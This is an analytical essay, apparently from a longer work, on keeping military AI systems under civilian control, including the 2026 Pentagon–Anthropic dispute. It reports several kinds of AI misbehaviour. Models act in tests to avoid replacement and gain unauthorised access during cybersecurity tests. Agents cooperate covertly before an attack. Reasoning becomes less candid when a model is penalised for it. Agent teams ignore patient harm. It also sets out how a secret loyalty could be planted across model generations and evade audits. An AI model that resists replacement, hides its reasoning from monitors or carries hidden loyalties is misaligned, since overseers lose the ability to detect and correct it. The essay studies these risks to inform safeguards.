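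Unlike O'Keefe's proposal, Anthropic's documents ask Claude to judge whether power is legitimate, by considering whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, openly and subject to checks. They also warn that existing laws may not be enough. This approach covers a president who first gets a captive legislature to legalise what he is about to do, but it leaves far more to the system's judgment than a rule about law does. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models but not every specialised one, so an army could end up using a model with different rules.

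A rule to follow the law would have been hard to apply in Seoul at 22:46. South Korea's president may declare martial law, and although the Court later held that Yoon had met neither the substantive nor the procedural conditions, it needed four months, sixteen witnesses and 114 pages (Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). Colonel Kim asked what the flight was for and withheld permission until he got an answer, which didn't require him to settle the constitutional question. An AI system could follow a similar rule. It could require a stated purpose for any domestic use of force and decline to act against a legislature, a court or an election authority without confirmation from a second body. Such a rule is narrow enough to test in advance, but a clever plotter would look for orders it didn't cover, as with the drones.

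### A veto for whoever writes the rules

Civilian control exists to let elected leaders decide even when their experts disagree, and an AI system that can refuse orders seems to take some of that power back. If an army's AI systems receive 100,000 lawful orders and wrongly refuse just one in a thousand, they refuse 100 of them, and some of those refusals could get soldiers killed. If the president can override any refusal, the safeguard can't stop the president's own unlawful orders, but if nobody can override a refusal, the system has a veto over the government.

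In practice, whoever wrote the system's rules would hold the veto. A soldier's idea of an unlawful order comes from his upbringing, his training and the military code that a legislature passed, while an AI system's comes largely from its developer, whose staff voters cannot dismiss. Part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over whether a supplier may limit what an elected government does with its product. A company could also get the rules wrong in good faith, or quietly write them to suit itself. A system with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its stated principal, could refuse a lawful order by claiming it was unconstitutional.

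The objection is strongest against rules that a company drafts alone. Legislatures already decide which military orders are crimes, and they could do the same for military AI, with courts to settle disputes. The developer would then implement public rules, much as an arms manufacturer builds to a specification. Civilians' right to be wrong helps to keep those rules short, because the system should refuse only orders that civilians never had the authority to give. It should carry out a lawful order even if it rates the order as foolish. But Davidson and his colleagues admit that it isn't clear what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when rival authorities disagree about what the law is.

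### Handing over the rifle

Refusing an order is different from refusing to be dismissed. A soldier can decline to fire on a crowd and still hand over his rifle when his officer demands it. Xu Qinxian did roughly this in 1989, when he refused to lead the 38th Army into Beijing but did not turn it against the government. MacArthur, a far more troublesome subordinate in most ways, also gave up his command when dismissed. An AI system built on this pattern would refuse to take part in an executive coup but could still be dismissed.

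Anthropic's constitution makes this distinction explicitly. Claude may act as a conscientious objector, but it may not avoid shutdown or retraining by lying, sabotaging its work or trying to escape. OpenAI likewise tells its models not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown, and not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. On paper, then, a developer can adopt separate remedies for both dangers.

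A soldier who refuses an order and hands over his rifle leaves it for someone else to use. Xu's refusal ended his career and did not stop the killing. Refusal stops an unlawful order only if the replacements also refuse, or if whoever gave the order runs out of time to find willing ones. Human replacements take time to find, brief and trust, and each attempt to recruit one lets more people know what is happening. A leader might replace an AI system in minutes by loading an older version, switching supplier or retraining it until it complies. The more easily an AI system accepts being replaced, the less its refusal protects people from whoever can replace it.

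If the AI system resisted replacement, a leader couldn't get around its refusal by replacing it, but civilian control would be at risk. A force that decides for itself when its civilian leaders have lost the right to dismiss it is a guardian army, however good its intentions. A better answer is to separate the power to give the system orders from the power to replace it, so that the person whose order it refused can't replace it alone. The law could require public notice, a delay, and a second signature from a legislative committee or a court. A president could still dismiss the system this way, but not on the same night it refused an order.

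Even peaceful refusal can decide who governs when enough agents refuse at once. On 31 January 2011 Egypt's army announced that it would not use force against the crowds demanding President Hosni Mubarak's resignation. He resigned eleven days later, and a council of generals took over the government. Unlike one private's moral choice not to fire, an army's refusal can determine who rules, even if every soldier in it would surrender his weapon on request. Copies of one AI system would refuse together, as an army does. If they misread the law, they could leave an elected government with no defence against an armed faction, whereas the same mistake in a human force might lead only one battalion to refuse. Buying systems from several developers would make such a mass refusal less likely, but it would also give someone plotting to seize power several suppliers to try.

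The distinction between refusing and resisting therefore works best where the refusing agent is one of many and the principal cannot quickly find another. It weakens as a single system takes over more of the force. A rule requiring a day's notice and a second signature to replace the system would probably have been enough in Seoul, where the Assembly needed less than three hours to act, but it would not have helped in Beijing, where the leadership had two weeks and could have supplied both signatures.

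## Which of these controls work on AI systems

Governments developed their controls on armies for people, who want to stay out of prison, care what their colleagues think and can be in only one place at a time. An AI system may have none of these traits, so some controls become weaker. But developers and governments can make others, especially monitoring and expiry dates, much tighter than they ever were for soldiers.

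### Rewards and punishments

An officer who attempts a coup risks dying in the fighting and breaking with friends on the other side. An AI system that runs as thousands of copies may lose nothing comparable, so *c*, the cost of a coup in McMahon and Slantchev's loyalty condition, may be close to zero. If so, its loyalty depends on how much it values its present position compared with ruling.

A government can give a general more reason to stay loyal by raising his pay and rank. These rewards matter to an AI system only if they serve something it values, so its loyalty depends almost entirely on what its training has led it to value. Even a very capable system has no reason to revolt if power wouldn't help it get anything it wants. But if it wants something that people would never allow, no reward they can offer will be enough to keep it loyal.

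Punishment also works differently for AI systems. A system that cares about future events does have something to lose from a failed revolt, because its developer would retrain or delete it. No government has had a power like retraining over its generals. Truman, for example, could remove MacArthur but could not change his opinion about China. A developer can try to change a model's values and then replace every copy, although it can correct only the misconduct it detects.

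A safe exit helped to persuade Rifaat al-Asad to leave Syria, and something similar may be possible for AI. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, the numbers that make up a trained model, for as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that some models had acted in tests to avoid replacement. The promise is cheap to keep, but it can influence only a system that cares whether its weights are kept and believes Anthropic. Such a system also lacks the leverage of soldiers who doubt a government's promises, since they can keep their guns while they wait to see whether it pays.

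### Complete records and unreliable readers

Developers should have a far better chance of detecting what Feaver calls shirking in an AI system than civilian officials have with a general. Officials in Washington never learned exactly what MacArthur told Chiang Kai-shek on Formosa, but a developer can store every instruction an AI system receives, every action it takes and the reasoning it writes before it answers. The developer can also put the same model through a simulated crisis a thousand times, which a general would not accept.

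Punishing a system for what its records show can make those records less informative, however. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good grade without doing the task as intended) also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

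If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, the 26 per cent rise means it took 126 by the end. Someone who read only the reasoning would have found about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this episode as a reason Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A principal who wants candid records has to avoid punishing the agent for what they contain, which is hard when they contain misconduct.

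Someone also has to search the records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further incidents as serious.

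No inspector general has had records like these, yet the evidence of the January incident lay in them for about seven months, until a request from outsiders led Anthropic's staff to the transcripts they had missed. There are so many records that AI has to do most of the reading. Using Claude to inspect Claude is a little like asking the army to audit itself, since a weakness in the model could affect both the conduct and the inspection.

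Outsiders have found the evidence much less reassuring than a low risk rating might suggest. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model has aims or tendencies its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues partly that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

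In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. This is like trusting an army because it is small, and the reassurance weakens as the models become more capable, even if their alignment stays the same.

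The company under review also controls much of what the public can learn. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review but made no redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where redactions mattered.

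Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and has compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority the evaluator METR has over it. A bank supervisor's authority comes from the state. Gyges seems right that METR cannot compel Anthropic, but wrong to dismiss what METR can do without that power, since it still published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic. For a military system, the legislature would need to choose the evaluators itself and give them a legal right of access.

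### Values and secret loyalties

Trained values do for an AI system roughly what professional ethics do for an officer. In some ways they are easier to work with. Every copy of a model starts with the same values, and a developer can test them in thousands of situations, including ones that officers rarely meet. South Korea's officers had decades to absorb the lessons of Gwangju, while a developer can revise a model's values for its next release. But anyone who gains control of training could change those values just as quickly, whereas someone who wanted to corrupt an officer corps would have to do it one person at a time.

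The worst case is a secret loyalty, which differs from singular loyalty because the government would not know whom its army served. Saddam Hussein filled his guards with relatives, and everyone could see whose side they were on. An AI system with a secret loyalty would behave like a neutral professional until whoever it secretly served needed it.

Forethought describes how a company's chief executive might make military AI systems loyal to him without the help of any human employee. He first replaces engineers with AI systems that obey him, then tells those systems to build the same loyalty into the next generation of models, which build it into the generation after that. Eventually a later model designs software for the armed forces. The military would test only the final product, but the order that created the loyalty may have been given several generations earlier. Government officials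 or foreign agents could try the same thing, but they would have to get into the company first.

Auditing research gives some reason to think that investigators can find hidden aims if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model deliberately trained to have a hidden aim. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. However, the hidden aim was not loyalty to a person, and the teams knew that something was wrong with the model, which a government buying a system would not know. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models built with secret loyalties, which were limited to narrow circumstances, and reports that these models can escape audits that rely on a model's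 outputs.

A government should not accept a military AI system based only on tests of its behaviour. Forethought recommends that auditors also inspect the training data and training code, and that developers protect both against tampering by their own senior executives. Companies will object that this exposes their most valuable secrets, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. That objection is reasonable for a commercial chatbot but much weaker for a system that could carry out a coup.

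### Copies and suppliers

Whatever misleads one copy of an AI model is likely to mislead the rest, so the copies do not check one another as Asad's rival guards did in Damascus. A shared supplier can also cause related failures. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet.

Buying models from different companies reduces this problem, but by less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more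 accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Suppose a government uses AI systems from three suppliers to look for illegal orders, and each system misses 10 per cent of them. If the systems fail independently, all three miss the same order one time in 1,000. But if half of each system's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss about one illegal order in 20. Adding a system from a fourth or fifth supplier would hardly help if it had the same blind spot.

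These studies measured errors on test questions and, in Kim and colleagues' case, in screening job applicants. They don't show whether different models would obey the same unlawful order. The correlation in ordinary mistakes is still a reason to doubt that one model would refuse an order another obeyed, because companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods.

Having several suppliers would help more against a secret loyalty, which is presumably planted in one company's models. This is a large part of Forethought's case for buying military AI from several independent providers. But a second company's AI system may have no stake in the outcome of a coup, unlike De Bruin's presidential guards. Its developers would have to train it to resist, and someone would have to give it the legal authority to do so. AI agents can also cooperate with each other. *OpenAI Agents'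 Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal agents did this before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Dividing work among AI agents also creates a danger even when no agent is disloyal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

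The agents had to choose between saving lives and keeping to the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, while a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half the cases.

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
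| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the widest gap here but the narrowest on another task, so tests of a single agent poorly predict how a team will behave. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work and were less likely to test whether the whole program was safe. When they noticed harm, they more often ignored it or treated it as somebody else's job.

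Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification together with one designated safety lead, which could change any part of the program. Since every team ran on a single model, the experiment doesn't show how models from different suppliers would behave together. But a government that splits its military AI among several companies will also divide responsibility, and should name someone to answer for the whole. Giving that job to an AI agent would recreate the guardianship dilemma on a small scale, because the agent with authority over every part of the system is the one most worth corrupting.

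### Permissions that expire

A soldier still has his rifle after his legal authority lapses, but an AI system needs computing power and usually network access whenever it acts, and other people can control both. Computer security already relies on expiry. Websites prove their identity with certificates that run out, and many services issue login credentials that last only a few hours. A defence ministry could likewise give an AI system a one-day credential for the ministry's weapons network. If nobody renewed it, the other machines on the network would ignore the system's messages, and no official would have to confront the system.

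Whether officers accept a dismissal depends on their guesses about what other officers will do. Expiring credentials also remove this guesswork, because a machine can check whether a credential is valid without predicting how other machines will respond.

Limits on computing chips could apply more widely. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND examined *offline licensing* as a way to enforce export controls. A chip would run only while it had a valid licence, which would authorise a fixed amount of computing. The licence requirement would apply to any model running on the chip, including a stolen copy. It would not affect chips built without the licensing mechanism, and an agent skilled at hacking might bypass it.

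How long a licence should last depends on how fast someone could misuse it. The crisis in Seoul was largely decided in two and a half hours, so a monthly licence would not have hindered Yoon if it had just been renewed. But a drone with a one-hour licence may stop working when an enemy jams its radio, and an enemy that destroys the licensing office could disarm a whole country. Nuclear weapons raised the same always/never problem: they must always work when authorised and never otherwise. A government could ease the problem by giving long licences to systems of little use in a coup, such as anti-submarine drones, and short ones to anything that operates in the capital.

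Who renews the permission matters even more. If the president alone renews it, the permission is as weak a check as America's national emergencies law, which lets presidents renew their own emergency powers each year. If the developer renews it, a private company can switch off part of the country's defences. A single official could refuse out of spite, take a bribe or die when renewal is due.

Adi Shamir's 1979 method for splitting a secret key is a partial answer. It divides the key among several people so that any group of a chosen size can reconstruct it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. Suppose five people hold shares and any three can renew a permission. Assume, using invented numbers, that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable and a 20 per cent chance of giving in to an unlawful demand.

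| Arrangement | Chance that too few holders are reachable | Chance that enough holders give in |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 20% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Splitting the key can reduce both risks at once, unlike giving complete copies of a nuclear code to more headquarters. The calculation assumes that the holders are independent, which they would not be if the president appointed all five. A legislature might therefore give one share to the defence ministry, one to a court, and others to committee members from both governing and opposition parties. The holders would have to renew the permission routinely, or each renewal would turn into a political fight like the one over American military pay in 2025.

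### What principal-agent theory can predict

Feaver's theory of working and shirking is based on principal-agent theory, the economics of delegating to people whose interests differ from the principal's and whose effort is hard to observe. Economists often measure the problem by the *agency rent*, what an agent gains beyond the minimum needed to make the job worth taking.

For example, a contractor succeeds 80 per cent of the time if he works and 40 per cent if he shirks. Working costs him 2. The principal sees only the result, and can pay a bonus for success but cannot fine him for failure. The bonus must be at least 2/(0.8 − 0.4) = 5 to make working worthwhile. The contractor then expects 0.8 × 5 = 4, of which 2 covers his effort and 2 is rent. If a shirker succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, the result would be better evidence of effort, so the necessary bonus would fall to about 3.3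 and the rent to about 0.7.

The economist Robin Hanson has used this literature to argue against Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who fears that people will gradually lose influence to the AI systems they delegate to. Hanson argues that this outcome would require enormous rents, while economists usually find modest ones. But ordinary rents may be enough, because AI systems could gain a little influence from each of many tasks and later use the total to cause serious harm. Principal-agent models estimate what an agent gains from a job but usually leave out what it does with those gains. Hemedti's gold income looked like an ordinary rent while he served Bashir, and later it helped him fight a war.

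The theory is less helpful for sudden disasters. Most of its models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they exclude cases where a system does something nobody had thought of. They also rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal. Hanson replies that unforeseen actions are common in human delegation too, and that people who think they matter for AI should build models that include them. Some economists doubt that they would learn much from such models, because the results would follow almost directly from what the modeller assumed the principal had overlooked. A fair reply is that supply and demand is also a simple model, and still useful.

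The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that principal-agent models normally assume enforceable contracts, which is a more serious gap for anyone trying to keep an agent dismissible. Feaver's theory has the same limit, since it applies only where soldiers accept punishment. One reply is that people would stop using AI systems they could not hold to their terms, but this assumes they could do without those systems. Another is that an AI system's training serves as its contract and needs no court to enforce it, because training shapes the system's values. That assumes training produced the intended values, which METR could not confirm.

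Competition normally limits an agent's rents, because the principal can hire someone cheaper or more honest. Easy copying of AI workers should increase competition, but copies with the same values don't really compete with each other. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying what a government should try to change, such as the chance of detection or the number of independent suppliers, than for predicting how much an AI agent would gain.

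### If the AI system is only a tool

One objection to this comparison is that a general can resent his dismissal, while an AI system may have no aims of its own and simply do what its operator tells it to. The objection has some force, since nothing in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment suggests that the agents wanted patients to die. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told that it was working in a simulation without internet access, so unauthorised access to a real system is not by itself evidence that it wanted to escape.

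But if the AI system is only a tool, the public needs to be able to dismiss the person or organisation running it. A general with a fully obedient AI force is more dangerous than MacArthur was in 1951, because MacArthur would have needed his staff to follow him if he had defied Truman, whereas this general would need only working credentials. An AI system that is only a tool would not resist dismissal for its own reasons, but it makes it easier for a leader to become impossible to remove.

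| Control | If the system has aims of its own | If it only obeys its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishments | Depend on what it values | Affect the operator as they would any official |
| Monitoring | Detailed, but penalties can teach concealment | Useful if the operator cannot alter the records |
| Trained values | Essential, but hard to verify | Useful only if they include limits on obedience |
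| Several suppliers | Useful if their models fail independently | Useful if no one person commands them all |
| Expiring permissions | Useful if the system cannot get round them | Useful if someone other than the operator renews them |

Governments will probably have to choose their controls before anyone knows which column applies. Forethought argues that the risk of a coup exists in both cases, and that a leader who seized power with misaligned systems might then lose it to them. Training a system to be more obedient to its operator reduces the danger in the first column but increases it in the second. An expiring permission avoids this trade-off if the operator does not control its renewal and the system cannot bypass it. Its expiry stops an unlawful operation whether the system or the minister giving it orders proposed it.

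## Removing an AI system from a military that depends on it

An expiring permission can stop an AI system overnight, but a defence ministry with no other way to do the system's work will probably keep renewing the permission. The last of the four requirements, that the work goes on after a dismissal, was seriously tested in 2026. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, took about seven months to remove Anthropic's Claude from its networks, and a war against Iran was under way for much of that time. The obstacle was the Pentagon's dependence on Claude, and there are no reports that Claude resisted.

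### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The model also reached military users through contractors such as Palantir, whose Maven Smart System supplies intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

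Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two bans.

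On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, which would mean treating Claude as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

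Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defence.

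### Limits or a veto

The Pentagon bases its case on the argument for civilian control, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's managers. On this view, Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do, so a supplier that adds its own limits overrules people with a better claim to decide. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

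Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, complained that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

Anthropic replied that its limits covered areas of use, which everyone knew in advance, and left operational decisions to the military. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law was written before AI could analyse data on whole populations. Before the ban, he had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael complained about. He had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

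The court record mostly supports Anthropic's account. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But the offer of exceptions, if Michael reported it correctly, blurred the distinction that Anthropic relied on. A fixed ban on autonomous weapons keeps the supplier out of the chain of command because nobody has to ask it for permission. Once a commander can call the company for an exception, someone there is helping to decide whether an operation goes ahead. A supplier can avoid this by refusing all exceptions, although that makes its limits harsher in an emergency.

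Civilians' right to be wrong lets them decide to build weapons that a supplier considers unreliable, but it does not oblige the supplier to sell them the parts. Companies often turn down government work without being accused of seizing a veto. Anthropic's refusal looked different because, until shortly before, Claude had been the only AI model authorised in classified settings (Fortune, 2026). If the military had also had three approved rivals to choose from, the same two limits would have been ordinary contract terms.

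### Seven months to leave

Trump and Hegseth announced the ban "on the eve of the Iran war" (Fortune, 2026), and the United States and Israel attacked the next morning. According to reports by the *Wall Street Journal* and Axios, relayed by the security company Malwarebytes (2026), US Central Command used Claude in the operation for intelligence assessment, target analysis and modelling. The president's order allowed six months for the change, so Central Command wasn't disobeying it. But the armed forces were relying in wartime on a supplier that their own secretary had just called a risk to national security.

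In mid-February an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Michael later described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders understood how far they might depend on one software provider, but by then the dependence was already a problem.

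Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two or three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products off all its systems within 180 days, or by about the start of September. Staff had already begun testing alternatives with 25 "power users", according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic tools in use against Iran.

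A Reuters story in Air Force Times reports that the removal sent some staff back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code, which many used to write software. Palantir had built parts of Maven's prompts and automated workflows with Claude Code and would have to rebuild some of its software. The head of RunSafe Security, a contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

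A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. In Feaver's terms these people were shirking, but unlike the officers in Seoul, they had no constitutional objection. They thought Claude was the better tool and the order was a waste. Others complied because, as one official said, "no one wants to end their career over this". Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven.

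Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports Michael telling reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September, that Maven had switched "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The move ran slightly past that deadline. In October the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but the BBC's sources said that Claude had remained in use until early that month, including in operations against Iran, according to 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*.

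The Pentagon did remove Claude, about a month late, and the war effort did not stop. How well the work continued is less clear. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, but he was defending his own policy. Another official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He was complaining mainly about the Pentagon's general AI platform, which did not let him build agents or connect the AI to his email, so his comparison is weak evidence of which model was best.

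The seven-month removal was tolerable only because the Pentagon could, in practice, trust Claude during that time. A government that found evidence of a secret loyalty in its targeting software would need to switch it off the same day. In 2026 that would have meant removing Claude from Central Command's work during a bombing campaign, with no other model approved and connected. The Pentagon could remove Claude slowly, but nobody tested whether it could have done so in an emergency.

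### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a statute about adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

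Lin's main evidence was the government's conduct. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin saw no sign that officials really believed the company would sabotage its products.

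The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case about Hegseth's use of a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk to its information systems. The majority held that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI.

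Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while Katsas and Rao had stressed how unpredictable AI models are.

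The judges also emphasised different technical facts. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The majority in Washington was concerned with what training had put into the model beforehand, and noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of models "shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. These points can both be well founded, because Claude could refuse a task halfway through even if Anthropic cannot shut it down remotely.

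But that danger is hardly unique to Claude. In San Francisco the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Government lawyers repeatedly cited an incident in which the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Washington ruling is therefore more persuasive on who should weigh the risks than on whether Claude is unusually risky.

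The rulings together leave the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its own systems. Lin's order blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

Neither court ordered the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin's injunction expressly allowed the department to change suppliers, and *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point about her August judgment. In April the Washington court refused to suspend Hegseth's designation, partly because it did not want judges managing how the military obtained vital technology during a war. The Pentagon was formally free to drop Claude throughout, but kept using it because it had no replacement ready.

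### Who could have stopped Claude

The government can drop a supplier by ending future purchases and forbidding use of what it already has. Hegseth could order this in an afternoon, but the order did not itself disconnect Claude from anything. Technicians and contractors had to find every place where Claude was in use, and the department had to order its suppliers to report the extent of their own reliance on it.

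Anthropic had much less power than the Pentagon at first suggested. Michael had warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. But deployed models are fixed files, and the military ran them on systems where Anthropic could not see what users typed. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its contract terms. In court, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly change the behaviour of a future model before delivering it. The Pentagon tests new models before approving them, but behavioural tests can miss a secret loyalty.

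A supplier's main leverage is its next model. An installed copy of Claude would have kept working as well as it did at first, but rival armed forces would have moved to better systems. Anthropic could have refused to provide upgrades or to help the military switch systems. Trump evidently worried about this, because he threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during the phase-out. The government's talks about Mythos show the same leverage, since it still wanted Anthropic's newest product after dismissing the company.

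Commanders and their staff could keep using Claude. They had permission for most of the year, and after the deadline they had the excuse that no replacement was ready. Each office only had to say that its own work was too important to interrupt that month, which would have been true of many of them during a war. No one had to defend a headquarters or openly defy the president.

Three months later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as the legal publication Lawfare recounted in October 2026. The government lifted its restrictions on the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 1 July, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Because Anthropic controlled access to the models, officials could act through one company and did not have to search thousands of offices.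 The models were also so new that customers had probably had little time to build their work around them.

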